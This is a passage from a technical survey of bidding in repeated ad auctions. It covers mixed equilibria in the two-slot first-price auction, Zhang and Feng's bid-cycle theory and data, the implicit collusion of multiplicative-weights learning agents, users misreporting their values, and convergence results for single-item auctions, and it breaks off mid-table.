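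The weaker bidder earns more by staying at the minimum than by climbing to w whenever α is above one third. Climbing earns it an average of (1 + α)(w − r)/4 per round, and staying at the minimum earns it α(w − r). The 60-cent advertiser would earn about 24 cents per round with the software and 43 cents by staying at 5 cents. It could have avoided this loss by entering a maximum of 17 cents, but calculating that figure required knowing how many clicks each slot brought. An advertiser that took the maximum to mean the value of a click would have entered 60 cents.

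### The mixed equilibrium

Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, so this auction has one. To find it, take α = 0.5 and r = 0 again, and suppose the bid steps are small enough to treat bids as continuous.

The weaker bidder can always earn at least w/2 by bidding 0. A bid above w/2 would earn it less than that even in the top slot, so it never bids above w/2, and the stronger bidder doesn't need to either. Let F(x) be the probability that the stronger bidder bids x or less, and let G(x) be the same for the weaker bidder. If the weaker bidder bids y, it gets the top slot with probability F(y), and its expected payoff is

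½(w − y)(1 + F(y)).

A bidder randomizes only if all the bids it uses earn the same. Bidding 0 earns the weaker bidder w/2, because the stronger bidder practically never bids exactly 0: a slightly higher bid costs almost nothing and beats a rival at 0. Setting the payoff equal to w/2 at every y gives

F(x) = x/(w − x) for x between 0 and w/2.

This is the stronger bidder's distribution, but it depends only on the weaker bidder's value because it must make the weaker bidder indifferent among its bids.

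If the two values are equal, both bidders use this distribution. With values of $1, half the bids are above 33 cents and none is above 50. The average bid is 31 cents, compared with 25 on the cycle, because higher bids are more likely than lower ones. Each bidder earns 50 cents per round. Since the two slots produce $1.50 of value, the seller gets the remaining 50 cents, the same as under VCG.

| v = w = $1, α = 0.5, r = 0 | Highest bid | Average bid | Seller earns per round | Each bidder earns per round |
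|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software with a maximum of $1 | $1.00 | 50¢ | 75¢ | 37.5¢ |
| Best-response cycle | 50¢ | 25¢ | 37.5¢ | 56.25¢ |
| Mixed equilibrium | 50¢ | 31¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| VCG, bidding true values | $1.00 | $1.00 | 50¢ | 50¢ |

The mixed equilibrium is a useful benchmark for revenue but a poor description of bidding on Overture. In the equilibrium, each bid is an independent random draw, whereas Overture's bids climbed step by step because each advertiser was reacting to the other's last bid. Simulations by Kolumbus and Nisan show that learning algorithms don't play the mixed equilibrium either.

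### When the two values differ

The stronger bidder can secure v − w/2 by bidding w/2, and in equilibrium all its bids must earn this amount. If it bids x, it expects to earn ½(v − x)(1 + G(x)). Setting this equal to v − w/2 gives

G(y) = (v − w + y)/(v − y) for y between 0 and w/2.

At y = 0 this equals (v − w)/v, so the weaker bidder bids exactly 0 in that share of the rounds and competes in the rest. If v is $2 and w is $1, it bids 0 in half the rounds.

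This differs from the published result. Theorem 3 in Kolumbus and Nisan has the same F, but it gives the weaker bidder the distribution

G(y) = (2v/w − 1) · y/(v − y),

which starts from zero, and it gives the stronger bidder a payoff of v/2 + (v − w)(1 − ln 2). The two versions of G agree when v = w. When v is larger, the theorem's version does not leave the stronger bidder indifferent. Against it, a bid of x earns

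v/2 + (v/w − 1)x,

which rises with x. The stronger bidder would always bid w/2 and earn v − w/2, so the stated distributions are not an equilibrium. With values of $2 and $1, the theorem's payoff is about $1.31, and the stronger bidder could have $1.50.

The error seems to come from the proof, which differentiates the indifference condition a second time and so loses the information about how often the weaker bidder bids 0. The proof then sets the missing constant by requiring the density between 0 and w/2 to integrate to 1, which leaves no probability for a bid of exactly 0. The later text by Kolumbus and Nisan, marked as published at the 2022 Web Conference, repeats the theorem without correction.

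Siegel's theory of contests gives an independent check. Its payoff theorem applies when the two values differ, and it gives each player's payoff without requiring the strategies. In this auction, the stronger bidder earns v − w/2 and the weaker one earns w/2. *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments* (Siegel, 2008) also gives a formula for the unique equilibrium strategies of two players. With the lower slot's clicks counted as already won, the formula yields the F and G derived here, including the probability of (v − w)/v at zero. The published version of this work is *Asymmetric Contests with Conditional Investments* (Siegel, 2010).

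Even Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations agree with this figure, since their weaker learner bids close to zero in roughly 1 − w/v of the rounds. The mistake does not affect their results for bidders with equal values, but when the values differ, it does affect their comparison between what learners earn and what they would earn in the Nash equilibrium.

The corrected payoffs are also what the bidders would earn under VCG, so the seller bears the whole loss whenever the weaker bidder gets the top slot. With values of $2 and $1, this happens in about 22 percent of rounds and wastes 50 cents of value each time. The seller earns about 39 cents per round instead of the 50 it would earn under VCG.

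The same derivation works for any α. With no minimum bid, the stronger bidder's distribution is

F(x) = αx/((1 − α)(w − x)),

and the highest bid is (1 − α)w. If the lower slot brings only a tenth as many clicks as the top one and w is $1, the stronger bidder bids more than 82 cents half the time and never more than 90. As α falls towards zero, its bids bunch up just below w, as they would with one slot. Siegel finds the same for contests in general: as the share that losers pay approaches zero, the stronger player wins almost always and total spending reaches its maximum. Best-responding bidders behave quite differently in this limit. They still climb from the minimum to just below w and drop back again, so the seller collects only about half of what the mixed equilibrium would bring.

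## Yahoo and Baidu: bid cycles as equilibrium play

Zhang and Feng (2011) argue in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* that bid cycles need not come from short-sightedness. The best-responding bidders in the two-slot auction look only one move ahead, but in Zhang and Feng's model, advertisers who weigh the future consequences of every bid can still raise their bids, drop them sharply and start raising them again, under both first-price and second-price rules. They look for the same pattern in bid records from Yahoo and from Baidu, the largest search engine in China.

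### Edgeworth's price war

The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who disputed the theory that two sellers of the same product will end up charging what it costs them. He showed that if sellers can produce only a limited amount, there may be no stable prices. Instead, they undercut each other until the price war becomes too costly, then raise their prices and start again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle.

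Maskin and Tirole showed in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988) that such a cycle can be an equilibrium even without limits on capacity. In their model, two sellers take turns setting a price, so each price stands for two periods, and all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Profit one period ahead counts δ times as much as profit now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

Their solution concept is Markov perfect equilibrium. "Markov" means that a seller's choice depends only on what affects its payoffs, here the rival's current price, and not on earlier prices. "Perfect" means that each seller's rule is a best reply to the other's from every possible price, including prices the two would never reach.

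One of their examples has seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of a sixth, and production is free. The sellers undercut each other step by step until the price is zero. Whoever then raises its price first loses a turn's sales, so each seller would rather the other did it, and they randomize. If δ is close to 1, a seller jumps back up to 5/6 with probability about 0.7 and otherwise waits. The same market with the same δ also has an equilibrium in which the price stays at the monopoly level, because each seller expects a cut to start a price war. So the theory allows cycles but doesn't predict them. In *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, Noel (2004) computed equilibria for more complicated markets, including some with three sellers or differentiated products, and found cycles in many of them.

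### Two advertisers who think ahead

In an ad auction the cycle is inverted, because advertisers outbid each other instead of undercutting. The loser still gets the lower slot. *Price Cycles in Online Advertising Auctions* (Zhang and Feng, 2005) analyzes first-price payment, and the 2011 article adds second-price payment. In the model, two advertisers see each other's bids and take turns changing their own, with v, w, α, r and ε defined as in the two-slot auction above.

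Under first-price payment, Zhang and Feng's equilibrium has two thresholds, which we can call L and H.

- The stronger bidder outbids its rival by one step if the rival's bid is below L. Otherwise it jumps to H.
- The weaker bidder outbids its rival by one step if the rival's bid is below H. Otherwise it drops to r.

Starting from r, bids climb one step at a time until they reach L. The stronger bidder then jumps to H, the highest bid at which the weaker one will still compete for the top slot. The weaker bidder drops to r, the stronger one lowers its bid to r + ε, and the climb starts again.

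H is the price at which the weaker bidder does about equally well by bidding for the top slot or dropping to r. If it bids b and its rival then outbids it, it gets the top slot for one period and the lower slot for the next, which is worth (1 + δα)(w − b). If it drops to r instead, it gets the lower slot for two periods, worth (1 + δ)α(w − r), and the next round of low bids comes two periods sooner. With δ = 0 the future doesn't matter, and H is the drop-out point of the best-response cycle, (1 − α)w + αr. Bidders who care about the future drop out earlier because they value the sooner return to low bids.

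Suppose v is $1.10, w is $1, α is 0.5, r is zero, δ is 0.5 and bids are in whole cents. The conditions then give L = 10 cents and H = 30 cents, and the cycle takes 12 moves. The seller collects about 12 cents per period on average. It would collect about 37.5 cents from bidders who look one move ahead, and 50 cents under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rules. Zhang and Feng advise search engines to make it easy for advertisers to change their bids, so that competition continues, but in this example the seller would earn much more from an auction that doesn't cycle.

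### When the cycle breaks down

Values that are far apart prevent the cycle. Zhang and Feng show that it can't occur under first-price payment if

v − w ≥ α(v − r).

The left side is what the stronger bidder earns if it pays its rival's full value to keep the top slot, and the right side is what it earns in the lower slot at the minimum price. In the paper's example, the bidders' values are 30 and 1, the minimum bid is 0.05, and the second slot gets 70 percent of the top slot's clicks. The stronger bidder earns 29 per period by bidding 1 forever and would earn about 21 in the lower slot, so it keeps the top slot. The cycle also disappears if the slots bring nearly the same number of clicks, as it does for bidders who look only one move ahead.

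Whether the first-price cycle exists also depends on how patient the bidders are. The 2011 article overstates its result when it says that the cycle exists for any δ between 0 and 1 as long as the bid steps are small enough. The proof doesn't check that L is above the minimum bid, and the 2005 version acknowledges that there is no cycle if L isn't.

In the same example with δ = 0.9, if the cycle continued, the weaker bidder would give up by 19 cents because it could expect another round of low bids. The stronger bidder could then hold the top slot at 19 cents and earn 91 cents per period. Even the lowest bid in the climb, one cent, earns it only about 83 cents per period because its rival then outbids it, so the stronger bidder would not lower its bid. But if it keeps its bid high, the weaker bidder has no round of low bids to wait for and will keep bidding until about 34 cents, at which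 point the stronger bidder would rather drop. Neither pattern is stable, so the equilibrium must be different, probably with some randomization.

Advertisers who change bids every hour or two surely don't discount the next move by half, so a realistic δ is close to 1. Zhang and Feng's simple cycle therefore requires implausibly impatient bidders. Their general point that cycling can be equilibrium play is better supported, because Maskin and Tirole prove that patient sellers can cycle in equilibrium. Those sellers randomize, as do the advertisers in the 2011 article when their values are equal. At the top of the climb, each advertiser bids one step higher with some probability and otherwise drops to the minimum.

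### Moving bids, fixed strategies

In such a cycle the bids keep moving, but each bidder's rule for choosing them stays the same, and neither can do better by changing its rule. Zhang and Feng compare it to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If the players take turns and can see each other's coin, each does best to turn their own coin over on every turn, so the play never settles.

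The same oscillating bids could come from forward-looking bidders in equilibrium, from software that looks one move ahead, or from learners whose strategies are still changing, so oscillation is not evidence that bidders have failed to learn. To tell these cases apart, one must check whether a bidder could earn more with a different bidding rule, given how its rival would react.

We can't answer this question by measuring regret. In the 12-move cycle above, the stronger bidder earns an average of 79 cents per period. Its rival never bids more than 10 cents, so a fixed bid of 11 cents would have earned 99 cents against the same bids, and the stronger bidder's regret is 20 cents per period. But the weaker bidder would have responded to a bid of 11 cents by bidding 12. Bidders can therefore have large regret in equilibrium, and having no regret doesn't mean they are close to a Nash equilibrium.

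### Bid jamming and second-price cycles

Under second-price payment, the leader has no reason to cut its bid to just above the next one, but bid jamming, a tactic already in use on Yahoo in 2005, can keep bids moving. The bidder in the lower slot raises its bid to one cent below its rival's, which costs it nothing and makes the rival pay almost its full bid. One reason to do this is that the rival may use up its daily budget, leaving the top slot available at a low price.

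Zhang and Feng assume that an advertiser choosing among equally profitable bids picks the one that costs its rival most. The stronger bidder might then hold the top slot while the weaker one jams it by bidding a cent less. But the leader can escape by cutting its bid two cents, which puts it in the lower slot for one period. The jammer now has the top slot and doesn't want it at that price, so it moves to a cent below the leader's new bid. The leader regains the top slot and pays two cents less in every later period.

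A patient leader will take this deal, and then no pair of bids one cent apart can last. Zhang and Feng find that this happens when the difference in values is small enough:

v − w < ε(3δ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − δ)).

With one-cent steps and an α of 0.5, cycling requires the bidders' values to be within 34 cents of each other if δ is 0.9, but within 2 cents if δ is 0.5. Patience therefore makes cycling more likely under second-price payment, but it undermines the simple first-price cycle. In the second-price cycle, bids climb until the weaker bidder no longer wants the top slot at the going price. The weaker bidder then jams, the stronger bidder drops to the minimum to escape the high price, and the climb starts again.

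This result is less solid than the idea behind it. Bidders respond to how the current bids came about as well as to the bids themselves, so the equilibrium is not Markov perfect. Zhang and Feng describe it as less robust for that reason. The equilibrium also requires advertisers who want to raise a rival's costs for no direct gain. Edelman and colleagues had already shown that second-price auctions for ad slots have equilibria with fixed bids, and the cycling result does not rule those out.

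There is some evidence of jamming. In *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search*, Ganchev, Kulesza and colleagues analyzed bids they collected on Yahoo in late 2006. In 92 of the 377 travel auctions with at least 19 bids, the second and third bids were no more than a cent apart, and they were between one and two cents apart in only 24. Across a much larger set of keywords, bids were within a cent of each other more often than independent bidding would produce. But the researchers looked at each auction only once, so they couldn't see which advertiser had changed its bid. They point out that some advertisers may bid a cent above the next bidder to avoid being jammed.

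### The bid records

Zhang and Feng's Yahoo data contain all 1,800 bids that 49 advertisers placed on one keyword in 2002, when Overture still ran the auction. Seven of the advertisers bid more than 100 times. The Baidu data cover one keyword from April 27 to July 19, 2009. They record clicks, each with the advertiser's bid at the time, so they miss any bid that an advertiser replaced before the next click.

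Zhang and Feng use a Markov-switching regression to find the phases of the cycle. It treats every bid as coming from one of two hidden states, escalating or collapsing. In both states the bid depends on the advertiser's own previous bid, the competing bid, the day of the week and the month, but the weight on the previous bid differs between the states. The procedure estimates the weights and the probability that each bid belongs to each state, so they don't have to classify bids by eye.

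| | Yahoo, 2002 | Baidu, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rule | First-price | Second-price |
| Median time between bids | 1.63 hours | 1.00 hour |
| Weight on own previous bid, escalating | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| Weight on own previous bid, collapsing | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Chance that a collapse follows an escalating bid | 6% | 15% |
| Chance that a collapse follows a collapse | 8% | 0.2% |
| Average escalating phase | 16.7 bids | 6.8 bids |
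| Average collapsing phase | 1.1 bids | 1.0 bids |
| Length of a cycle | 29 hours | 8 hours |

Each bid depends on the advertiser's last bid while bids are escalating, but hardly at all during a collapse. The 2005 article used 1,613 bids from June 2002 to June 2003 and a somewhat different regression, and found a cycle of about 23 bids. An advertiser typically raised its bid by 2 cents during the escalation and cut it by 21 cents in the collapse.

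These estimates show many small increases and a few sharp drops, which is only part of what the theory predicts. In the model, bids collapse when they reach a threshold. The regression cannot represent this, because its chance of a collapse depends only on the current state, not on how high bids have climbed. On Yahoo, that chance is almost the same after a collapse as after an increase, so the estimates alone would fit random drops. The bid charts are better evidence, since they show repeated climbs followed by falls.

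The estimates also don't separate forward-looking bidders from software that looks one move ahead. The first-price model predicts that the stronger bidder jumps to H just before the collapse. Testing for this jump would help, but Zhang and Feng don't do so. The entries Edelman published for another Overture keyword don't suggest a jump, as the two leading bids before the fall were $10.00 and $10.02.

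Zhang and Feng consider two other explanations for the cycles. The first is that autobidders caused them. Zhang and Feng argue that software which checks a keyword at fixed intervals should leave regular gaps between bids, and they find no such regularity. They add that an advertiser still has to choose the strategy its software follows, but this argument is weakened by the possibility that Overture's advertisers chose only a maximum bid and left the rest to the program. The second explanation is that demand or costs changed. Such changes should follow daily or weekly rhythms, but advertisers changed their bids every 2.3 days on average on Yahoo and every 1.3 days on Baidu. The changes would also have to affect advertisers one after another to produce bids in sequence. Zhang and Feng consider this unlikely but can't rule it out.

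They also couldn't see what a click was worth to each advertiser or how many clicks each slot brought, so they couldn't calculate the thresholds and compare them with the actual peaks. The 2005 article still concluded that bidders were following the equilibrium strategy. The 2011 article is more careful, calling its results "by no means a proof of the theory". The Yahoo data are also only partly first-price, because Auto Bidding was available from late June 2002.

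One keyword per search engine is very little evidence. Ostrovsky and Edelman provide more for first-price payment, having found the saw-tooth on most of the 1,000 Overture keywords they examined. The evidence for second-price payment comes largely from the one Baidu keyword, since the observations of rapid changes in ad rankings on Google and Yahoo in 2005 did not include bids. *The Effects of Bid Pulsing on Keyword Performance in Search Engines* (Shi and Dong, 2014) reports that about 60 percent of advertisers in a Yahoo data set changed their bids frequently, but frequent changes need not form a cycle.

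The assumption of two fixed rivals may be a bigger problem. Pin and Key (2011), in *Stochastic Variability in Sponsored Search Auctions*, found in real auction data that an advertiser usually enters many auctions with varying opponents and conditions. Such an advertiser has no single rival bid to beat by a cent, and it can't easily tell whether a rival has lowered its bid or isn't in that auction.

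## Multiplicative-weights agents in the two-slot auction

Kolumbus and Nisan simulated the two-slot auction with agents that learn from results, unlike the advertisers in Zhang and Feng's model, who plan ahead, and Overture's software, which followed a fixed rule. Two no-regret agents bid against each other repeatedly, each trying to earn as much as it can given the value per click that its user has entered. The auction has only a mixed equilibrium, with no stable pair of bids, and the agents didn't play that equilibrium in the simulations.

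### The update, round by round

The agents use the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which gives every bid a weight of 1 at the start and picks bids in proportion to their weights. After every auction it updates the weights:

new weight of b = old weight of b × (1 + ε)^(u(b)/h),

where u(b) is what b would have earned against the rival's actual bid, h is the largest possible payoff and ε is the learning rate. This is the exponential version, Hedge. A linear version multiplies each weight by 1 + ε·u(b)/h instead, and Kolumbus and Nisan report the same results for both.

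Suppose a click is worth $1 to each agent, the second slot brings half as many clicks as the first, and the only possible bids are 0, 15, 30 and 45 cents. If the rival bids 15, a bid of 0 earns 50 cents in the lower slot, a bid of 15 ties and earns 63.75 cents on average, and bids of 30 and 45 win the top slot and earn 70 and 55 cents. This auction has no pure equilibrium, because the best response to 0 is 15, to 15 is 30, to 30 is 45, and to 45 is 0.

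Suppose a bid's weight doubles for every 10 cents it would have earned. If the rival bids 0, 15 and 30, then 45 three times, the agent's probabilities for its next bid change as follows.

| Round | Rival's bid | Chance of 0 next | Chance of 15¢ | Chance of 30¢ | Chance of 45¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 51% | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 15¢ | 11% | 55% | 30% | 4% |
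| 3 | 30¢ | 13% | 39% | 42% | 6% |
| 4 | 45¢ | 23% | 43% | 28% | 6% |
| 5 | 45¢ | 38% | 41% | 16% | 6% |
| 6 | 45¢ | 53% | 35% | 8% | 4% |

The agent follows its rival upwards. When the rival reaches 45, the best response is to drop to 0 immediately, but the agent weights each bid by its total payoff over all rounds, so 0 becomes its most likely bid only after three rounds at 45. The learning rate ε here is far too high for real use. An agent meant for many thousands of auctions would have a much smaller ε, and its bid probabilities would shift over hundreds of auctions.

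### Two agents that move together

In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, the two slots have click rates of 1 and 0.5. Bids are multiples of a small step, such as one cent, and an agent can't bid more than the value its user entered. Kolumbus and Nisan don't state in the text how many auctions these runs lasted, though some second-price runs in the same paper lasted 50,000 auctions and others 5 million.

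When both values are $1, the bids never settle. They rise gradually to about 50 cents, fall back towards zero and rise again, much like the bids on Overture. The two agents bid nearly the same amount throughout, so the pairs of bids in Kolumbus and Nisan's frequency map lie along the diagonal. Independent draws from the mixed equilibrium would scatter the pairs across the whole square between 0 and 50 cents.

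Taken alone, each agent's bids match the equilibrium frequencies. The agents therefore spend about four times as long at each cent near the top of the climb as at each cent near the bottom, whereas best-responding bidders spend equal time at each.

The agents' bids move together because the agents learn from nearly the same history. An agent's weights depend only on its own value and the rival's past bids, so two agents with equal values that have been bidding alike have similar weights. Each agent still draws its bid independently, so the bids can match this closely only if nearly all the weight is on a few neighboring bids.

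When the values are unequal, say $2 and $1, the two agents bid nearly the same amount in some rounds, and in most of the others the weaker one bids close to zero. The stronger agent's bids roughly follow the equilibrium distribution. Kolumbus and Nisan summarize this with a formula in which a bid x is drawn from the stronger bidder's equilibrium distribution. The stronger agent bids x, and the weaker one bids x with probability w/v and 0 otherwise. The payoffs this implies agree well with the simulated ones.

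Other algorithms gave similar results, including follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to each bid's past payoff and picks the bid with the highest total. Giving recent rounds more weight made no real difference.

### Why matching bids cost the seller money

With equal values of $1, the seller collects the higher bid plus half of the lower one. If the agents drew their bids independently from the equilibrium distribution, the higher bid would average 38.6 cents and the lower one 22.7, so the seller would get 38.6 + 11.4 = 50 cents per round. If the agents match each other's bids, both bids average 30.7 cents and the seller gets 46 cents.

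Each agent bids each amount just as often when the two bids match as when they are independent. When the bids differ, the higher one applies to the slot with twice as many clicks, so the seller earns less when they match. The average gap between independent bids is about 16 cents, and the seller loses a quarter of that.

The four cents go to the users, who each get 52 cents instead of 50. Kolumbus and Nisan call this a weak form of implicit collusion, although the agents don't communicate and neither accounts for the other's payoff.

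The two slots together produce $1.50 of value per round, so the seller's share is 33 percent in the mixed equilibrium and 31 percent when the agents match. The introduction to Kolumbus and Nisan's paper gives 50 and 46 percent because it measures revenue against the $1 value of a click. It compares these with an 11 percent figure, discussed below, which is a share of the full $1.50.

### What is proved and what is only simulated

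Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the two agents always bid the same amount, with the equilibrium frequencies, their bids form a coarse correlated equilibrium, so neither would gain by switching to one fixed bid. Each agent earns ¾ ln 2, or about 52 cents, while any fixed bid between 0 and 50 cents would earn 50. They also show that matching bids form a coarse correlated equilibrium with other frequencies, such as the evenly spread bids of the best-response cycle, or frequencies proportional to the size of the bid, which earn each agent 50 cents. They do not prove that the agents reach any of these equilibria, and they leave open why the first one appears.

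Multiplicative weights is mean-based, so it almost never chooses a bid whose average payoff so far is clearly below another's. If each agent's bid frequencies converge, any bid an agent keeps using must therefore be a best fixed bid against the rival's long-run frequencies. Each agent's frequencies must then be those of the mixed Nash equilibrium, even if the two agents' bids are correlated. The evenly spread pattern can't last, because a fixed bid of 25 cents does best against it and the agents would move towards that bid.

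The 52 cents are harder to explain. With a fixed learning rate, a Hedge agent can't earn more in the long run than the best fixed bid would have earned against the same rival bids. In each auction its total weight grows by a factor of at least

(1 + ε)^(expected payoff/h),

because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. The average weight at the end can't exceed the weight of the best bid, which is (1 + ε)^(U/h), where U is that bid's total payoff. The agent's expected payoffs therefore add up to U at most. Against a rival with the equilibrium frequencies, the best fixed bid earns 50 cents per round, so the agent can't average 52.

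Two Hedge agents can't keep matching each other's bids while their bid frequencies converge. If the frequencies converge, each agent earns 50 cents and so does the seller, as in the mixed equilibrium. If the agents keep matching, the frequencies must keep shifting, so play doesn't settle even when averaged over time. The difference would be hard to see in a chart from a finite run, because a shift of about five percentage points in the share of bids below some level is enough to make a fixed bid worth 52 cents. So the simulations are good evidence that current bids don't settle, but weaker evidence that their long-run frequencies settle or that the seller permanently loses four cents.

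The formula for unequal values is also an approximation. With values of $2 and $1, it gives the stronger agent about $1.48 per round, but a fixed bid of 50 cents would earn $1.50. A no-regret agent's average payoff can't stay below what a fixed bid would earn in the long run.

Kolumbus and Nisan call the simulated payoffs "very far" from those in the Nash equilibrium, but they compare them with their published equilibrium, which understates the stronger bidder's payoff when the values differ. The formula gives the seller 38 cents per round, compared with 39 in the correct equilibrium. When the values differ this much, the learners' average results are almost the same as in the mixed equilibrium, although their bids are far from independent.

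### The game between the users

Each user tells its agent what a click is worth and can misreport that value. In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan treat this choice as a game. Each user enters a value, the agents play a long series of auctions, and the users receive their average payoffs, calculated at their true values. In equilibrium, neither user can gain by entering a different value. Kolumbus and Nisan find that users generally have an incentive to misreport, including in the two-slot auction, but not in the first-price auction for one item if the agents are mean-based.

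The stronger agent's bids depend on the weaker agent's value, not on its own value. Suppose a click is worth $1 to both users, but the first user enters $10. The second user's agent then competes for the top slot in only a tenth of the rounds. The first user gets nearly all the top-slot clicks and pays about 31 cents for each, the same as if it had entered $1. Exaggerating therefore costs the first user nothing as long as the other user's entry is lower.

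The second user still earns about 50 cents per round from the lower slot, which it gets almost free. Its best reply is to enter 1/(6(1 − ln 2)), or about 54 cents. The first agent's bids then fall by nearly half. The table shows the payoffs per round from Kolumbus and Nisan's formula, with the mixed equilibrium for comparison.

| Values entered (true value $1 each) | First user | Second user | Seller | Seller's share of the $1.50 |
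|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium, no misreporting | 50¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ | 33% |
| $1 and $1 | 52¢ | 52¢ | 46¢ | 31% |
| $10 and $1 | 68¢ | 50¢ | 32¢ | 21% |
| $10 and 54¢ | 82¢ | 51¢ | 17¢ | 11% |
| $10 and $10 | −$1.55 | −$1.55 | $4.60 | over 100% |

As the first user's entry rises without limit, its payoff approaches 83 cents and the second user's approaches 50 cents, which leaves the seller a ninth of the total value. If the platform sets a maximum entry above about $3.26, one user entering the maximum and the other entering 54 cents is an exact equilibrium. Without a maximum, a very high entry against 54 cents is an approximate equilibrium, because the first user would always gain slightly from a higher entry.

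There are two such equilibria because either user can be the one who exaggerates, and each would prefer to be. If both enter more than $3.26, the user with the higher entry pays more than $1 per click on average and so loses money. If their entries are equal, both lose money. The game has the structure of Hawk-Dove, in which each player wants to be aggressive but two aggressive players do worst. Kolumbus and Nisan don't say how the users would decide who gives way.

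The 11 percent figure also depends on a very weak incentive. Once the first user has entered $10, the second gains about half a cent per round by entering 54 cents instead of the true value of $1. That change gives the first user another 15 cents and costs the seller the same amount. If the second user entered $1, the seller would be left with 21 percent. The first user's incentive is much stronger, since exaggerating raises its payoff from 52 cents to 68.

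Correlated bidding explains little of this loss. When the values entered are $10 and 54 cents, the second agent competes in only about one round in twenty, so it hardly matters whether its bids are correlated with the first agent's. The seller would lose about as much if the agents played the mixed equilibrium for those values.

The proof that these entries form an equilibrium assumes that the agents follow the formula, and Kolumbus and Nisan confirmed that assumption only by simulation. In the simulations, when one user entered $2, the other did best by entering about 54 cents. When one entered 54 cents, the other's payoff kept rising towards 83 cents as it raised its own entry. Kolumbus and Nisan worked out this game only for users who value a click equally. A user would also need to know its rival's value, or experiment for a long time, to find these entries.

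Users may also be able to influence the agents through payments. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each user instruct its agent to pay the other agent, depending on how both act. In a one-item first-price auction with mean-based agents, some user always gains by starting to pay, so making no payments is not an equilibrium. With two users, the seller's revenue in the resulting equilibria is low but positive. In second-price auctions, it can fall almost to zero. They don't analyze auctions with several slots.

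### Newer work on several slots

Nobody has yet proved whether no-regret agents settle in a first-price auction with several slots, even in the long-run frequencies of their bids. The newest work on learning, including *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) and the work of Ahunbay and colleagues, is deliberately limited to one item. Feng and colleagues proved convergence for several slots, but only in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, where bidding one's true value is optimal, and their proof requires all the agents to bid at random for a while first.

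Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study agents that learn to avoid an action if some other action has almost always done better. They prove that when such agents play each other in any game with finitely many actions, the agents almost never use strategies that repeated elimination of dominated strategies would remove. Multiplicative-weights agents are in this class, even with a learning rate that falls over time, which can stop them from being mean-based. In price competition between two similar sellers, this elimination leaves only prices near the competitive level.

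The same theorem gives a much weaker result in the two-slot auction. A weaker bidder never does better bidding above w/2 than bidding zero, so elimination removes those bids. The stronger bidder then has no reason to bid more than one step above w/2. Nearly all bids between 0 and w/2 survive, because each is a good reply to some other bid. So the theorem limits the height of the saw-tooth but doesn't determine whether the cycling stops.

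A stricter learning rule would rule out matching, though the bids could still keep moving. Ordinary regret compares the agent's results with one fixed bid, while swap regret compares them with what the agent would have earned by consistently replacing one bid with another, such as bidding 31 cents every time it bid 30. Hartline explains that agents without swap regret approach a correlated equilibrium. Matching bids don't form one, because an agent that bids 30 cents whenever its rival does would gain by bidding 31 on those occasions, taking the top slot every time instead of half the time.

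*Learning in Repeated Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions* (Galgana, 2023) studies a closely related auction in which bidders compete for several identical units and pay their own bids. In the Nash equilibria of that auction, the winning bids are uniform and revenue and efficiency are high, but no-regret learning doesn't guarantee any of these properties.

Two papers find stable bids in multi-slot first-price auctions where bidders have budgets. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) defines an equilibrium in which each bidder multiplies all its values by one factor, no greater than 1, to stay within its budget. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) computes the equilibrium bids, which are unique, for markets as large as those on major ad platforms. These bidders lower their bids to stay within budget, not to get the same slot for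 less, so they have no reason to lower them after a rival does. The uniqueness result also doesn't show that agents that start with other bids would learn to bid this way.

Budgets can also change whom unstable bidding harms. In *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) study second-price auctions in which each bidder has a budget or a target return. They prove that, under a smoothness condition, a bidder whose multiplier fluctuates a lot must have high regret. In their simulations with three bidders, cycling makes everyone's regret grow in proportion to the number of auctions. In the two-slot first-price auction, by contrast, agents can cycle indefinitely and still do as well as the best fixed bid, so regret gives them no reason to stop.

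## One item for sale: when no-regret and gradient learners converge

Most theorems about learning bidders concern a first-price auction for one item, such as a page with a single ad slot. With no second slot to fall back on, bids can settle where the highest-value bidder wins and pays about the second-highest value. Kolumbus and Nisan call this the second-price outcome. Learners often reach it, but the guarantees depend on which algorithm they use, how many of them share the highest value, and whether their values stay fixed.

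### Mean-based algorithms

Many of these results apply to all mean-based algorithms. Let A(b) be the average payoff that a bid b would have earned over all past rounds, and let V be the largest value any bidder can have. An algorithm is mean-based if there is a sequence γₜ, shrinking to zero, such that whenever another bid's average exceeds A(b) by more than Vγₜ, the algorithm chooses b in round t with probability at most γₜ.

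Mean-based algorithms include follow-the-leader, which always picks the bid with the best average so far, and ε-greedy, which does the same except that it bids at random in a shrinking share of rounds. Multiplicative weights is also mean-based if it counts every past round equally. Follow-the-leader is mean-based but is not a no-regret learner, because a rival can predict its bids.

In *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2023) work out when bidders using these algorithms reach a pure Nash equilibrium. Each bidder has a fixed whole-number value and can bid any whole number below it, and a fair lottery settles ties. To justify the fixed values, the researchers give the example of a few large travel sites competing all day for the ad slot on "hotel booking".

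### Why the number of top bidders matters

The answer depends on how many bidders share the highest value, v. In the last row, w is the second-highest value.

| Bidders with the highest value | Their equilibrium bids | Share of rounds in equilibrium | Current strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | v − 1 | Approaches 1 | Settle at v − 1 |
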